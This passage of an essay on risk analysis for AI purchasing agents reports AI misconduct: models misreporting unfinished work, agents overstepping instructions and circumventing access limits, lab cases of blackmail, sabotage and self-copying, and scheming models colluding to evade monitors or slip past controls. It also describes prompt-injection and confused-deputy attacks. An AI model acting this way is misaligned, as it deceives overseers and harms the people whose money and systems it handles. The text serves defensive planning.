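Mixing models from different families helped only partly. The correlation between them fell to 0.40, which makes ten models equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so a firm that judges its protection by the number of vendors it uses will overestimate it. Begin and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion parameters, and their questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation,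 so the exact figures may not hold for today's leading models or for invoices.

They still give a sense of what a second copy is worth as a checker. When errors are rare and their correlation is 0.70, a bad payment that gets past one copy will get past the next about 70% of the time, so the second copy catches at most about 30% of bad payments. If its check costs two cents, it is worth buying for a $20,000 payment whenever p is above 1 in 300,000, so the firm should probably buy it. But the check will do little when a strange invoice or a planted instruction fools every copy. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that the copies' agreement would then look like confirmation.

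Firms normally insure against ruinous risks, but this is becoming harder for AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, relays a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurers cannot yet estimate how often AI losses will occur (p in the formula) or how large they could be (L). They also fear that one model's failure could produce thousands of claims at once. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thought that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not a thousand or more linked claims. Some specialist insurers sell AI cover with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer, which might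 be enough for this firm if it could get the policy.

A cap on total daily payments is a much cheaper precaution. Suppose most of the firm's payments are small and total about $2 million on an ordinary day. The firm tells its bank to send no more than $3 million a day unless a named manager approves the excess. One bad day can then cost at most $3 million instead of $30 million, whatever caused it. If the cap costs $1,000 a year in phone calls and late payments, its break-even probability is 1,000/(0.9 × 30,000,000), or one ruinous day in 27,000 years. Hardly anyone could be confident that the true risk is lower than that.

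The cap limits the loss per day, so the total loss still depends on how soon someone notices. After a week of undetected theft, the firm would have lost $21 million. The cap also works only if the agent cannot raise it, so the bank should enforce it.

### When harm comes at the worst moment

Using one average value of p for every payment assumes that the chance of harm does not depend on the size of the loss. That may be roughly true when the cause is a misread decimal point, but it is false when a thief plants instructions in an email, because he wants the largest payment he can get. It would also be false for a misaligned model that was after money.

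Suppose 40 of the month's 20,000 payments are for $200,000 each. If two harmful payments fall at random, the chance that either is one of those 40 is about 0.4%. If a thief chooses them, both will be among the 40, and the firm will lose $400,000. The overall rate of harmful payments is one in 10,000 in both cases, but when a thief chooses, the rate among large payments is one in 20. A month without harmful payments is not much reassurance about the large ones, since it includes only 40 of them.

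A thief can also lower e. He may wait for a day when the reviewer is away, or split one large theft into payments of $39,000, each below the firm's threshold for checks. The daily cap still works against splitting because it applies to the day's total.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on when researchers should assume the worst, distinguishes bad outcomes that happen by chance from those that something is seeking. The harm from chance failures depends on how common they are, so a firm that prevents half of them has halved the harm. Against an opponent who searches for gaps, closing most of them may achieve very little, because he will use one that remains. In the essay's example, ten clever people inspect the proposals of an AI that wants to get something harmful past them. The AI will probably find something they miss, even if harmful proposals are only a tiny fraction of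 what it could suggest.

The purchasing firm faces both kinds of problem. It can use the average rate of misread invoices to decide how much to spend on catching them. For planted instructions, it should work out the most an attacker could steal with one email and limit that amount directly.

### Expected value against maximin

The break-even rule applies expected value, which means choosing the option with the best average result. Maximin instead means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities, so it is attractive when nobody can supply them.

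The standard objection to expected value is that it can favour a gamble with a serious chance of ruin for a slightly better average. Someone who counts only dollars would see no difference between the two firms with $30 million, but their owners would. One remedy is to include in the loss what the business would have earned and what its staff and creditors would suffer, as well as the money in the account. That helps, but the answer still depends on a probability that may be little more than a guess.

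Critics object that maximin ignores probability. Someone who follows it strictly must give up any gain, however large and likely, to avoid even a remote chance of a slightly worse outcome.

Maximin can also lead to too little caution. The worst result of a $200,000 payment is a loss of $200,000 without the clerk's check and $200,002 with it, since the clerk could miss the problem and the firm would still have paid for the check. A strict follower of maximin would therefore refuse the check even if one in ten payments were fraudulent. He would accept the cap at almost any price below $27 million, because it reduces the worst day's loss from $30 million to $3 million. He would not necessarily go back to human clerks, since a dishonest clerk with the same authority could also empty the account.

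A workable compromise is to rule out ruin first and use expected value for everything else. The firm sets the cap so that no single day can bankrupt it, then applies the break-even rule to individual payments. It must still make some judgements about probability, because many things could conceivably ruin it and it cannot guard against them all, but the judgement is easy for a precaution that costs as little as the cap.

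### Schneier's case against worst-case thinking

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, an essay for CNN, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) criticized worst-case thinking, which he defined as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He argued that people who think this way consider an action's risks but not its benefits, and unfairly require the person proposing the action to prove that the worst case is impossible. He also argued that worst-case thinking can support either side of any question, since building a nuclear plant risks a meltdown and not building one risks a power shortage. Finally, he wrote that it rewards ignorance, because people can fill gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine. In his view, people can be too careful, for instance by refusing to fly because planes crash.

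Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, illustrates the habit with a remark that the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Dick Cheney, then US vice president. Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. In the break-even formula, this means setting p to 1, so the purchasing firm would have to check every payment above $4.

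Evans also describes the harm such thinking can do. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the United States built no new nuclear plants for 30 years, and he thinks the coal and oil plants built instead surely did far more harm than the accident. He also blames new airport security for thousands of extra road deaths, because the long queues led travellers to drive instead. An overcautious purchasing firm would have a smaller version of this problem if its suppliers went unpaid while invoices waited for approval.

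Schneier's objections refute some arguments about AI agents. A manager who says that an agent must not run because it might empty the account ignores the benefits and demands proof that no record could supply. She also overlooks the risk from people, such as the payroll thief Cynthia Whitehead. But the objections do not refute the assumption of possible harm when a firm applies it with the break-even rule, because the firm then estimates the cost of each precaution and rejects those that cost too much, as in the case of checks on $20,000 payments.

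Schneier's complaint about ignorance has less force here than in the debates he had in mind. A month of records puts an upper limit on the rate of ordinary errors, so the manager can't assume any rate she likes. When an attacker chooses the moment, the worst case is a reasonable forecast of what he will try, though not of whether he will attack at all. Schneier also thinks whoever proposes a change should have to justify it. In a firm that has always used clerks, the agent is the change, so its supporters have as much to justify as those who want the precautions.

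### Herley's objection that nothing could prove a precaution unnecessary

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley makes a different complaint, that no evidence can refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because someone may break in later. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that a system without the measure is secure. The list of necessary measures can therefore grow after new attacks but cannot shrink, however long a system goes without one.

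Herley had used a six-character password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this did not disprove the advice to use a stronger one. Password advice kept growing until it became absurd. Someone with 100 accounts who used a separate random password for each, as advised, would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 places of pi.

The weaker claim that a measure improves security is often no easier to test. Lifeboats make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. Attackers may also go elsewhere for a while, or the attack may be so rare that a difference would take years to show.

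The claim that AI agents need human approval can easily become impossible to disprove. If the firm loses no money, people will credit the approvals if it has them and luck if it doesn't. Herley regards the waste as most serious when an unnecessary measure keeps using resources, especially human effort. A $2 check on all 20,000 payments costs $40,000 every month. An unnecessary cap wastes much less, because the firm sets it once and seldom thinks about it again.

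His partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. The break-even formula makes that fairly easy because the firm can measure e. It can slip 100 forged invoices into the clerk's queue and count how many get through. If the clerk stops five instead of fifty, the claim that the check catches half of bad payments is wrong, and the break-even probability on a $200,000 payment rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000. Testing the check on real fraud would take much longer. If the firm checked a random half of its payments and one payment in 10,000 was harmful, it would need nearly four years to have a good chance of detecting a difference.

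Testing the clerk with forged invoices measures how well the clerk handles forgeries, but not how often real ones will arrive. Herley's objection therefore still holds against anyone who predicts disaster without saying when it will happen. It holds less strongly against a claim about a rate. If someone claims that more than one payment in 50,000 is harmful, 150,000 clean payments of the same kind would be strong evidence against the claim, provided that staff would have noticed any harmful ones.

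Herley also answers those who reject such calculations because nobody knows the probabilities. He says that people who justify measures with claims that no evidence can refute end up choosing among those measures by their own sense of what is plausible, so they are still guessing at probabilities without writing them down.

### How aviation ties reliability to severity

Aircraft regulators have combined probability with worst-case planning for decades. The FAA classifies failures by their effects and sets stricter limits on how often the more serious ones may happen. The limits below are approximate averages for each type of failure.

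| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience for passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
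| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Each step in severity, from minor to catastrophic, divides the permitted rate by 100. The break-even formula scales the same way, since a loss 100 times as large divides the break-even probability by 100.

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours came from a rough calculation. When British regulators drew up safety standards for Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that failures in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of one in 10 million hours for all such failures together. Adding up every possible cause proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of potentially catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share of the target, or one in a billion.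 The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed with it have had an acceptable record in service. It does not treat the figure as a forecast of accidents, and it warns that a calculation alone will generally not show that a design meets the standard. Littlewood and Strigini also doubt that testing can prove such rates.

A second rule requires designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. The FAA allows a few exceptions, including one for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable person would dismiss them. A manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to claim that exception. The FAA also treats several failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so two backup systems that share a power supply may count as one.

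Under that definition, all the copies of the purchasing agent's model count as one part. The firm would have to assume that they can all fail on the same day and make sure it would survive, which the daily cap does. The FAA adds that no common cause may disable both a part and the safeguard that contains its failure. A cap enforced by the agent's own software would fail that test, but one enforced by the bank would probably pass.

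Aviation's probabilities are harder to apply here. The FAA's analysis covers broken parts, design errors, crew mistakes and bad weather, but its definition of outside events excludes sabotage and other deliberate acts. A rate per flight hour makes much more sense for a valve that wears out than for a thief who studies the firm's payment schedule before emailing its agent. To guard against those emails, the firm can borrow the rule that it must survive any single failure, but it has no equivalent of the one-in-a-billion figure.

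## Choosing how bad a failure to plan for

The purchasing firm could lose $200,000 because its agent misread an account number, because a thief's email redirected the payment, or because the agent was secretly diverting money itself. The bank would see much the same transfer in each case. A precaution against one cause may do nothing about the others, so the firm has to decide which of them to plan for before it can estimate what any precaution is worth.

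An operator can choose among the three levels of assumption in the table. Each level includes the ones above it and rules out something else the operator might have relied on.

| What the operator assumes | How the purchasing firm might lose money | What the firm can no longer rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes mistakes or takes unwanted shortcuts | It pays disputed invoices to clear a backlog by Friday | The agent's judgement about how to reach a goal |
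| An outsider may steer the agent | An email that looks like a supplier's gives a new account number, and the agent pays into it | The material that the agent reads |
| The agent pursues a harmful aim of its own and hides it | It sends money to an account of its choosing and records the payment as an ordinary order | The agent's account of what it has done |

The last row is the worst-case assumption.

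### Mistakes and unwanted shortcuts

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its guidance on AI agents with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly". They also advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

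An operator can follow this instruction without an opinion about the model's goals. In one of the agencies' examples, an organisation tells an agent to keep a system running as much as possible, and the agent switches off security updates because they require restarts. This keeps the system running but makes it easier to attack.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) provides strong evidence for this level. It summarises an investigation early that year in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had.

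Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control, describes the everyday kind of failure in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026. The models he had mostly used, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished after skipping parts of the task, usually the harder ones. Yet if he asked whether the model had completed all its instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. Greenblatt gives models unusually long and difficult tasks, so most users probably see less of this. He thought there was about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be much rarer within a year, but he expected something similar to persist in work that even experts find hard to judge. The firm should therefore expect more trouble when a model assesses whether a new supplier is reliable than when it matches an invoice to an order,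 which is easy to check by comparing the two.

More capable models can also get further with an unwanted shortcut. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case involving the long-running model whose internal use the company paused. Staff had told it to post its benchmark results only to an internal channel, but the public benchmark's instructions asked participants to publish theirs. The model followed the benchmark and spent an hour getting past the limits on its access, where earlier models had given up. So a limit that stopped last year's purchasing agent may not stop its replacement.

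The wording of a goal matters too. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when told to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective". They saw this only in certain test environments, but a firm that tells its agent to cut costs and nothing else might find it lying to suppliers about rival quotes.

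At this level, the operator tells the agent what it should achieve and what it must not do. The operator also prefers actions it can undo, and checks results against something other than the agent's own report. The purchasing firm could compare each invoice with the order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. Every use of an agent warrants some such precautions, because every agent makes mistakes.

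It is less clear whether the purchasing agent should be running at all, since sending money to other people's accounts is not obviously a low-risk task. The agencies do not explicitly rule it out. In their scenario of a compromised procurement agent, they blame the agent's broad access, which the organisation reviewed only once, and other agents' reliance on the compromised agent's output. One could reasonably read their guidance as allowing the agent to prepare orders and pay small invoices from known suppliers, while people handle large payments, new suppliers and changes of bank details.

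The agencies also suggest looking for ways to remove low-value work before automating it. If the firm's 400 suppliers each send 50 invoices a month, it could ask each for one monthly bill instead. A clerk could then check all 400 payments for $800 at the earlier price of $2 each, or a few times that if longer bills take longer to read. Checking all 20,000 would cost $40,000. Some suppliers would refuse to wait for their money, but the firm might need the agent for far fewer payments than it thought.

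The agencies write partly for governments and critical infrastructure, where a failure harms people who never agreed to the risk, which is a good reason to put containment ahead of efficiency. A firm that risks mainly its own money is freer to use the break-even rule.

### An outsider steering the agent

Outsiders can use an agent's authority through prompt injection, and people inside the organisation who have less authority than the agent can use it by making requests. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent that has broad access to company devices so that it can install security patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. A human technician might have wondered why the two requests came together, but the agent carries out both,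 and the second destroys records that might have exposed an intruder.

The agencies invented that scenario, but in OpenAI's incident a model found a benchmark's instructions in its working material and followed them instead of its user's, even though nobody had written them to mislead it. A thief could exploit the same weakness by writing instructions for a purchasing agent. Axios reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were both more open to harmful misuse in some tests where they operated a computer, so an operator should not count on the model to refuse.

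The agent's error rate on ordinary invoices is a poor guide to how it would handle instructions from a thief. To plan for a thief, the firm has to make sure that his instructions alone cannot move money. If an email announces a new bank account, for example, a clerk can phone the supplier on the number already in the firm's files. The same call would also catch a typing error in a genuine email.

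A use warrants this level when outsiders can get text to the agent and the agent can do something they would want. A program that summarises public web pages for one reader, with no tools and no private data, meets only the first condition. An agent that sorts the firm's own archive may meet neither, if no outsider wrote any of it. The purchasing agent meets both once it receives an email from a stranger, so the firm should plan for outsiders steering it even if it has never seen an attack.

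### A harmful aim that the agent hides

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and the AI Policy Network want the US government to go further. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that agencies should treat models in high-stakes work as they treat employees who might betray them. They reduce the official definitions of insider risk to two elements: authorised access to information, systems or other resources, and actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not.

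This definition does not require malice. It covers a spy, a careless clerk, and an employee who leaks documents because he believes it is right. It also covers an AI agent that accidentally mishandles classified files. But existing programmes mostly define an insider as a person, so an agency could give a model the same access as a cleared employee without any of the checks that go with it.

Pistillo and colleagues rely mainly on laboratory evidence for misalignment. In research settings, models have leaked information without permission, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Models have also secretly sought greater access and lied to their overseers, which would make other harm worse and harder to find. Pistillo and colleagues concede that a model that misbehaves in a staged, adversarial test will not necessarily do so in real use. They cite only occasional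 anomalies from real use.

That concession matters because other investigators looked for hidden aims in real use and found little. METR gave staged demonstrations little weight and relied more on actual incidents. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It also found agents noticeably weaker at stealth and strategy than at engineering. Greenblatt complains about dishonest reports but does not think they come from coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. Models may also recognise staged tests, and The Decoder reports signs of this in a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo.

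Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. Their human cases include Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who hid his spying for decades, and nobody has caught a model doing anything comparable.

The evidence could change quickly, though. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, but METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Companies have released stronger models since.

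In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic rated the danger of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". By August, after a series of security incidents, it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That month the newsletter writer thezvi quoted a reporter who had heard from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI slowed its training as a result, but the phrase could mean anything from overstated results to sabotage.

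An operator who plans for hidden aims can no longer treat the agent's records and explanations as evidence of what it did. The operator also can't rely on one copy of the model to check another, since both might share the aim. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, and monitoring it continuously so that someone can block harmful actions. Both measures would also help with mistakes and steering. Their last recommendation, which is specific to hidden aims, is that agencies have measures that prevent harm even when a model has evaded both the tests and the monitoring. Agencies should also decide beforehand which behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access, much as they do for staff with security clearances.

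The memorandum covers only government agencies and contractors, which now use models on classified networks, where a leak cannot be undone. AI companies have a similar problem, because their models help write the software that would contain later models. The argument for assuming the worst is strongest in uses like these, where a model with a hidden aim could do damage that the operator could neither limit nor repair.

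The purchasing firm's position is different, but it should still work out what the agent could do if it were trying to steal. The bank's cap is enough only if someone notices a theft within days, and an agent that falsifies the order records could hide one for longer. The firm can cheaply remove most of this risk by having a clerk compare the bank's own statement each morning with delivery records the agent cannot change. If the clerk would notice a large theft within a day or two, the firm can survive the worst case and has little reason to pay for elaborate tests of the agent's intentions.

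### The case for planning against an adversary

Researchers in AI control defend the worst-case assumption on more general grounds. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* distinguishes two defences against scheming models, which hide their aims and work against their safeguards. Alignment means making sure that a model is not scheming, while control means making sure that it could not cause unacceptable harm even if it were. A scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both fail. The essay compares this to how companies with serious security plan for some of their employees to be compromised, because it is too hard to rule this out for every employee.

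One argument for control is that intent is hard to test. A scheming model would behave well whenever it thought someone was checking, so testers can't tell from good behaviour alone whether a model is honest. They can more easily measure what a model can do, by having it try as hard as possible to cause harm in a safe setting and seeing whether the precautions hold.

Such tests are also fallible, because testers may overlook a method of attack or fail to draw out the model's full ability. The Redwood essay suggests that if the test results lead to an estimate below 1% for the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model, the true figure might be more like 5% to 20%.

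The other argument is that precautions that hold against a deliberate, competent adversary will also hold against anything weaker. Even so, in Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of control, says he thinks only about half of control research should make the most conservative assumptions.

### Where a plan for an adversary falls short

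The second argument is sound for a single harm. The bank's cap, for example, limits a day's losses whether they come from theft or a misplaced decimal point. But protecting a firm against theft does not necessarily protect it against all its errors.

Suppose a change in the ordering system leads the agent to pay one invoice in 500 twice. The firm's payments average about $3,000, so it overpays by $120,000 a month. Nearly all the duplicates fall below the $40,000 threshold at which a clerk checks payments, and they add only about $4,000 a day, so the daily cap does not stop them either. Honest suppliers will usually return the money, but only if someone notices. A rule that rejects repeated invoice numbers would cost almost nothing. Someone planning only for a cunning adversary could easily overlook it, because a thief gains nothing when the firm pays its real suppliers twice.

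Some precautions against an adversary can cause errors. Control researchers consider limiting what a model knows, since information about its safeguards could help it evade them. A purchasing firm that applied this idea too strictly might not tell its AI agent which payments the clerks had corrected, and the agent would be more likely to repeat its mistakes.

The two problems also differ in what counts as success. The Redwood essay treats catching a scheming model in the act as a win, because the discovery would give people a strong reason to shut the model down until they had a credible solution. Catching one misread invoice only lets the firm recover that payment, and the firm still has to reduce the number of misread invoices next month.

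Shlegeris acknowledges that a worst-case plan may also reject simple measures that would probably work. His example is using one copy of a model to watch another. This is easy to arrange and may work very well if the copies do not collude, but anyone who assumes they will collude would give it little credit. Anthropic's February report considers models that pursue dangerous goals only occasionally, as well as persistent schemers and models that make innocent mistakes. A second copy may catch an occasional lapse, unless the same input triggers one in both copies.

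Asking Greenblatt's question, whether the agent really completed every instruction, takes even less effort. It worked on the models he used, though it is useless against a competent liar. The purchasing firm could ask the agent this after every batch of invoices, as long as the firm does not treat a yes as proof.

A sensible plan therefore sets its outer limits, such as the bank's cap, by assuming an adversary, and bases its other choices on the firm's actual mistakes. For dangerously capable models, Shlegeris similarly recommends putting most of the effort into working under the conservative assumptions, while giving some extra weight to measures that those assumptions undervalue.

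### The objection that control guards against the wrong danger

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, makes a broader criticism in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He accepts that the first AIs able to transform research might scheme successfully, and he finds other researchers' estimates of 2% to 20% sensible. But he thinks most of the danger to humanity comes from superintelligence, the much more powerful systems that would follow. Advocates of control hope the earlier AIs will help people make the later ones safe.

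Wentworth thinks the most likely path to disaster is "slop, not scheming". An early AI produces a safety plan that looks good but is wrong. The researchers cannot test it on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and they do not understand the problem well enough to spot the flaw, so their company goes ahead with the plan. Precautions against scheming would not help, because no AI intended harm.

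Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but it did not persuade him that control should get less than, say, 20% of safety research. He thought stopping an early AI from escaping or sabotaging research was clearly worthwhile, and he counted getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found their real disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects early scheming to be either unlikely or fairly easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

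A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* assumed a 10% risk of disaster from early AIs and a 99% risk from superintelligence. The commenter also assumed that each billion dollars of research adds one to the log-odds of surviving the danger it addresses, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and concluded that both problems deserve billions. On these assumptions, however, the chance of surviving both dangers starts at 0.9%. The first billion raises it to 0.96% if spent on control and to 2.4% if spent on aligning superintelligence. The model therefore supports Wentworth's view that aligning superintelligence should be funded first, but it assumes that money buys progress equally easily on both problems, and nobody knows whether that is true.

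Most operators will never have to make that choice, but they have to deal with slop. For example, the purchasing agent might recommend moving all the firm's orders to one supplier, in a tidy memo with a wrong figure for delivery costs. If the memo convinces the manager to sign a bad three-year contract, the cap, the bank statement and the phone calls to suppliers will not have stopped her. She needs a reviewer who can rework the figures. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when nobody had told them what to look for, so she should ask specifically about the costs.

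Another commenter, who did not oppose control, worried that preventing small disasters would keep people from becoming alarmed until an AI arrived that nobody could contain. Similarly, if a firm's bank blocks an agent from spending $4 million in a day and everyone is simply relieved, nobody may find out why the agent tried to spend the money.

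## Telling distrust of the model from distrust of its vendor

Suppose the bank does block an attempt to spend $4 million in a day, and the manager wants to know why the agent tried. It may have made a mistake, or a thief's email may have steered it. But the firm did not train the model and may not run it either, so she also has to consider the vendor. Distrust of a vendor calls for different precautions from distrust of its model, and a firm that confuses the two can spend heavily on one problem while staying exposed to the other.

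A malicious vendor could sell the firm's prices to a competitor or train the model to favour certain suppliers. An honest vendor might do harm under government pressure. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without its usual restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A careless vendor might leave the firm's invoices on an unprotected server or replace the model without warning. A model can also misbehave even if its vendor is honest and careful, because nobody yet knows how to train one that never does. And an outsider can steer even a well-trained model through prompt injection.

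| Remedy | Vendor that is hostile or under a government's pressure | Careless vendor | Model that misbehaves despite a good vendor | Outsider using prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the vendor | Weak: the vendor may break it secretly, or a government may override it | Good, if the vendor has to pay for its mistakes | Compensation at most | Compensation at most |
| Audit of the vendor | Some help, though a hostile vendor will hide things | Good | Little | Little |
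| Choice of jurisdiction | Good against a particular government's orders, weak against bad intentions | Little, beyond easier lawsuits | None | None |
| Running the model on one's own machines | Keeps data from the vendor and prevents remote shutdown, but leaves any planted behaviour in place | Prevents leaks by the vendor and surprise updates | None | None |
| Limits on the agent's access | Restrict what the model can do, but not what the vendor does with data it holds | Restrict the damage from a bad update, but not from a leak by the vendor | Good | Good |
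| Monitoring of the agent's actions | May catch harmful payments, but not misuse of data by the vendor | May catch a bad update, but not a leak by the vendor | Good | Good |

Access limits and monitoring help whatever the source of the harm, because the bank's cap prevents a $4 million loss in one day whoever is to blame. They don't protect data the firm has already sent to the vendor. Contracts, audits and the choice of jurisdiction mostly affect how the vendor behaves, so a firm could sign a strict contract with a domestic vendor, audit it every year, and still lose $200,000 to one planted email.

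Contracts also depend on someone noticing a breach. Anthropic prohibited the Pentagon, one of its customers, from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. But as the California court found, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A purchasing firm that forbids its vendor to train on the firm's invoices has much the same problem.

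### Why a private copy behaves the same

An AI model is mainly a large file of numbers, called weights, which the vendor sets during training. Usually the vendor keeps the file, and a firm that uses the model to process invoices sends them to the vendor's computers. If the vendor supplies a copy instead, the firm can run it on its own machines and the vendor never sees the invoices. But moving the file doesn't change how likely the model is to give each possible answer, because that depends on the weights and the invoice. A model that misreads decimal points or follows instructions in a stranger's email will do so just as often on the firm's own machines.

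The Pentagon had a version of this arrangement. It used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partners. According to evidence that the California court treated as undisputed, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. A delivered model did not update itself, so Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested on imitations of real work before approving it.

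This settled several worries about the vendor, including spying and a remote off switch, but it did not address the model's own faults, which the court also treated as undisputed.

A private copy may come with fewer safeguards. The commercial version of Claude has a system that looks for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervenes. The equivalent in Claude Gov can only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. An operator that shuts out the vendor therefore has to do more of the monitoring itself. Hiding data from the vendor also doesn't hide it from everyone else. If the purchasing agent can send email, a planted instruction could still get it to forward the firm's invoices to a thief.

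The firm does gain control over when it changes versions. It can keep a version that has paid 100,000 invoices properly and test the replacement before switching, whereas a vendor that hosts the model may retire the old version on its own schedule.

### Vendors that restrict their own models

Doubting a model does not imply doubting its maker, since a vendor can have reason to restrict a model it trained itself. In *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) set out Google DeepMind's plan to treat sufficiently capable AI agents inside the company as untrusted, although they consider current models neither strategic nor egregiously misaligned. OpenAI similarly paused its use of its own long-running model. Neither company was accusing itself of bad faith, just as an employer can run an insider risk programme without thinking it has hired badly.

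Anthropic's two prohibitions for the Pentagon also came partly from doubts about its own model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also warned that surveillance with Claude could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He said Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic also had moral and political reasons, including a belief that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

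People can also distrust a vendor more than its model. In the lawsuit that followed, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model but said it could not trust Anthropic.

A vendor's rules for how its own staff use its model are useful evidence for a customer. The purchasing firm could ask what the vendor lets the model do in the vendor's accounts department. If people there have to approve the model's larger payments, the firm would need a good reason not to require the same.

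### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process for top secret work, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its bans on using Claude for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were already in force. That autumn, the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it, and he gave Anthropic three days to decide.

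Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The following week Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The four-page memorandum behind the decision combined doubts about the model with doubts about the vendor. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, wrote in it that AI models are vulnerable to manipulation, that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected to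 Anthropic's terms, to its statements in the press, and to a question one of its executives had raised about Claude's use in an operation.

In court, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggested that the agency suspected malice or even negligence. Refusals like these are a good reason to test a model before relying on it, but they reveal little about its vendor's intentions.

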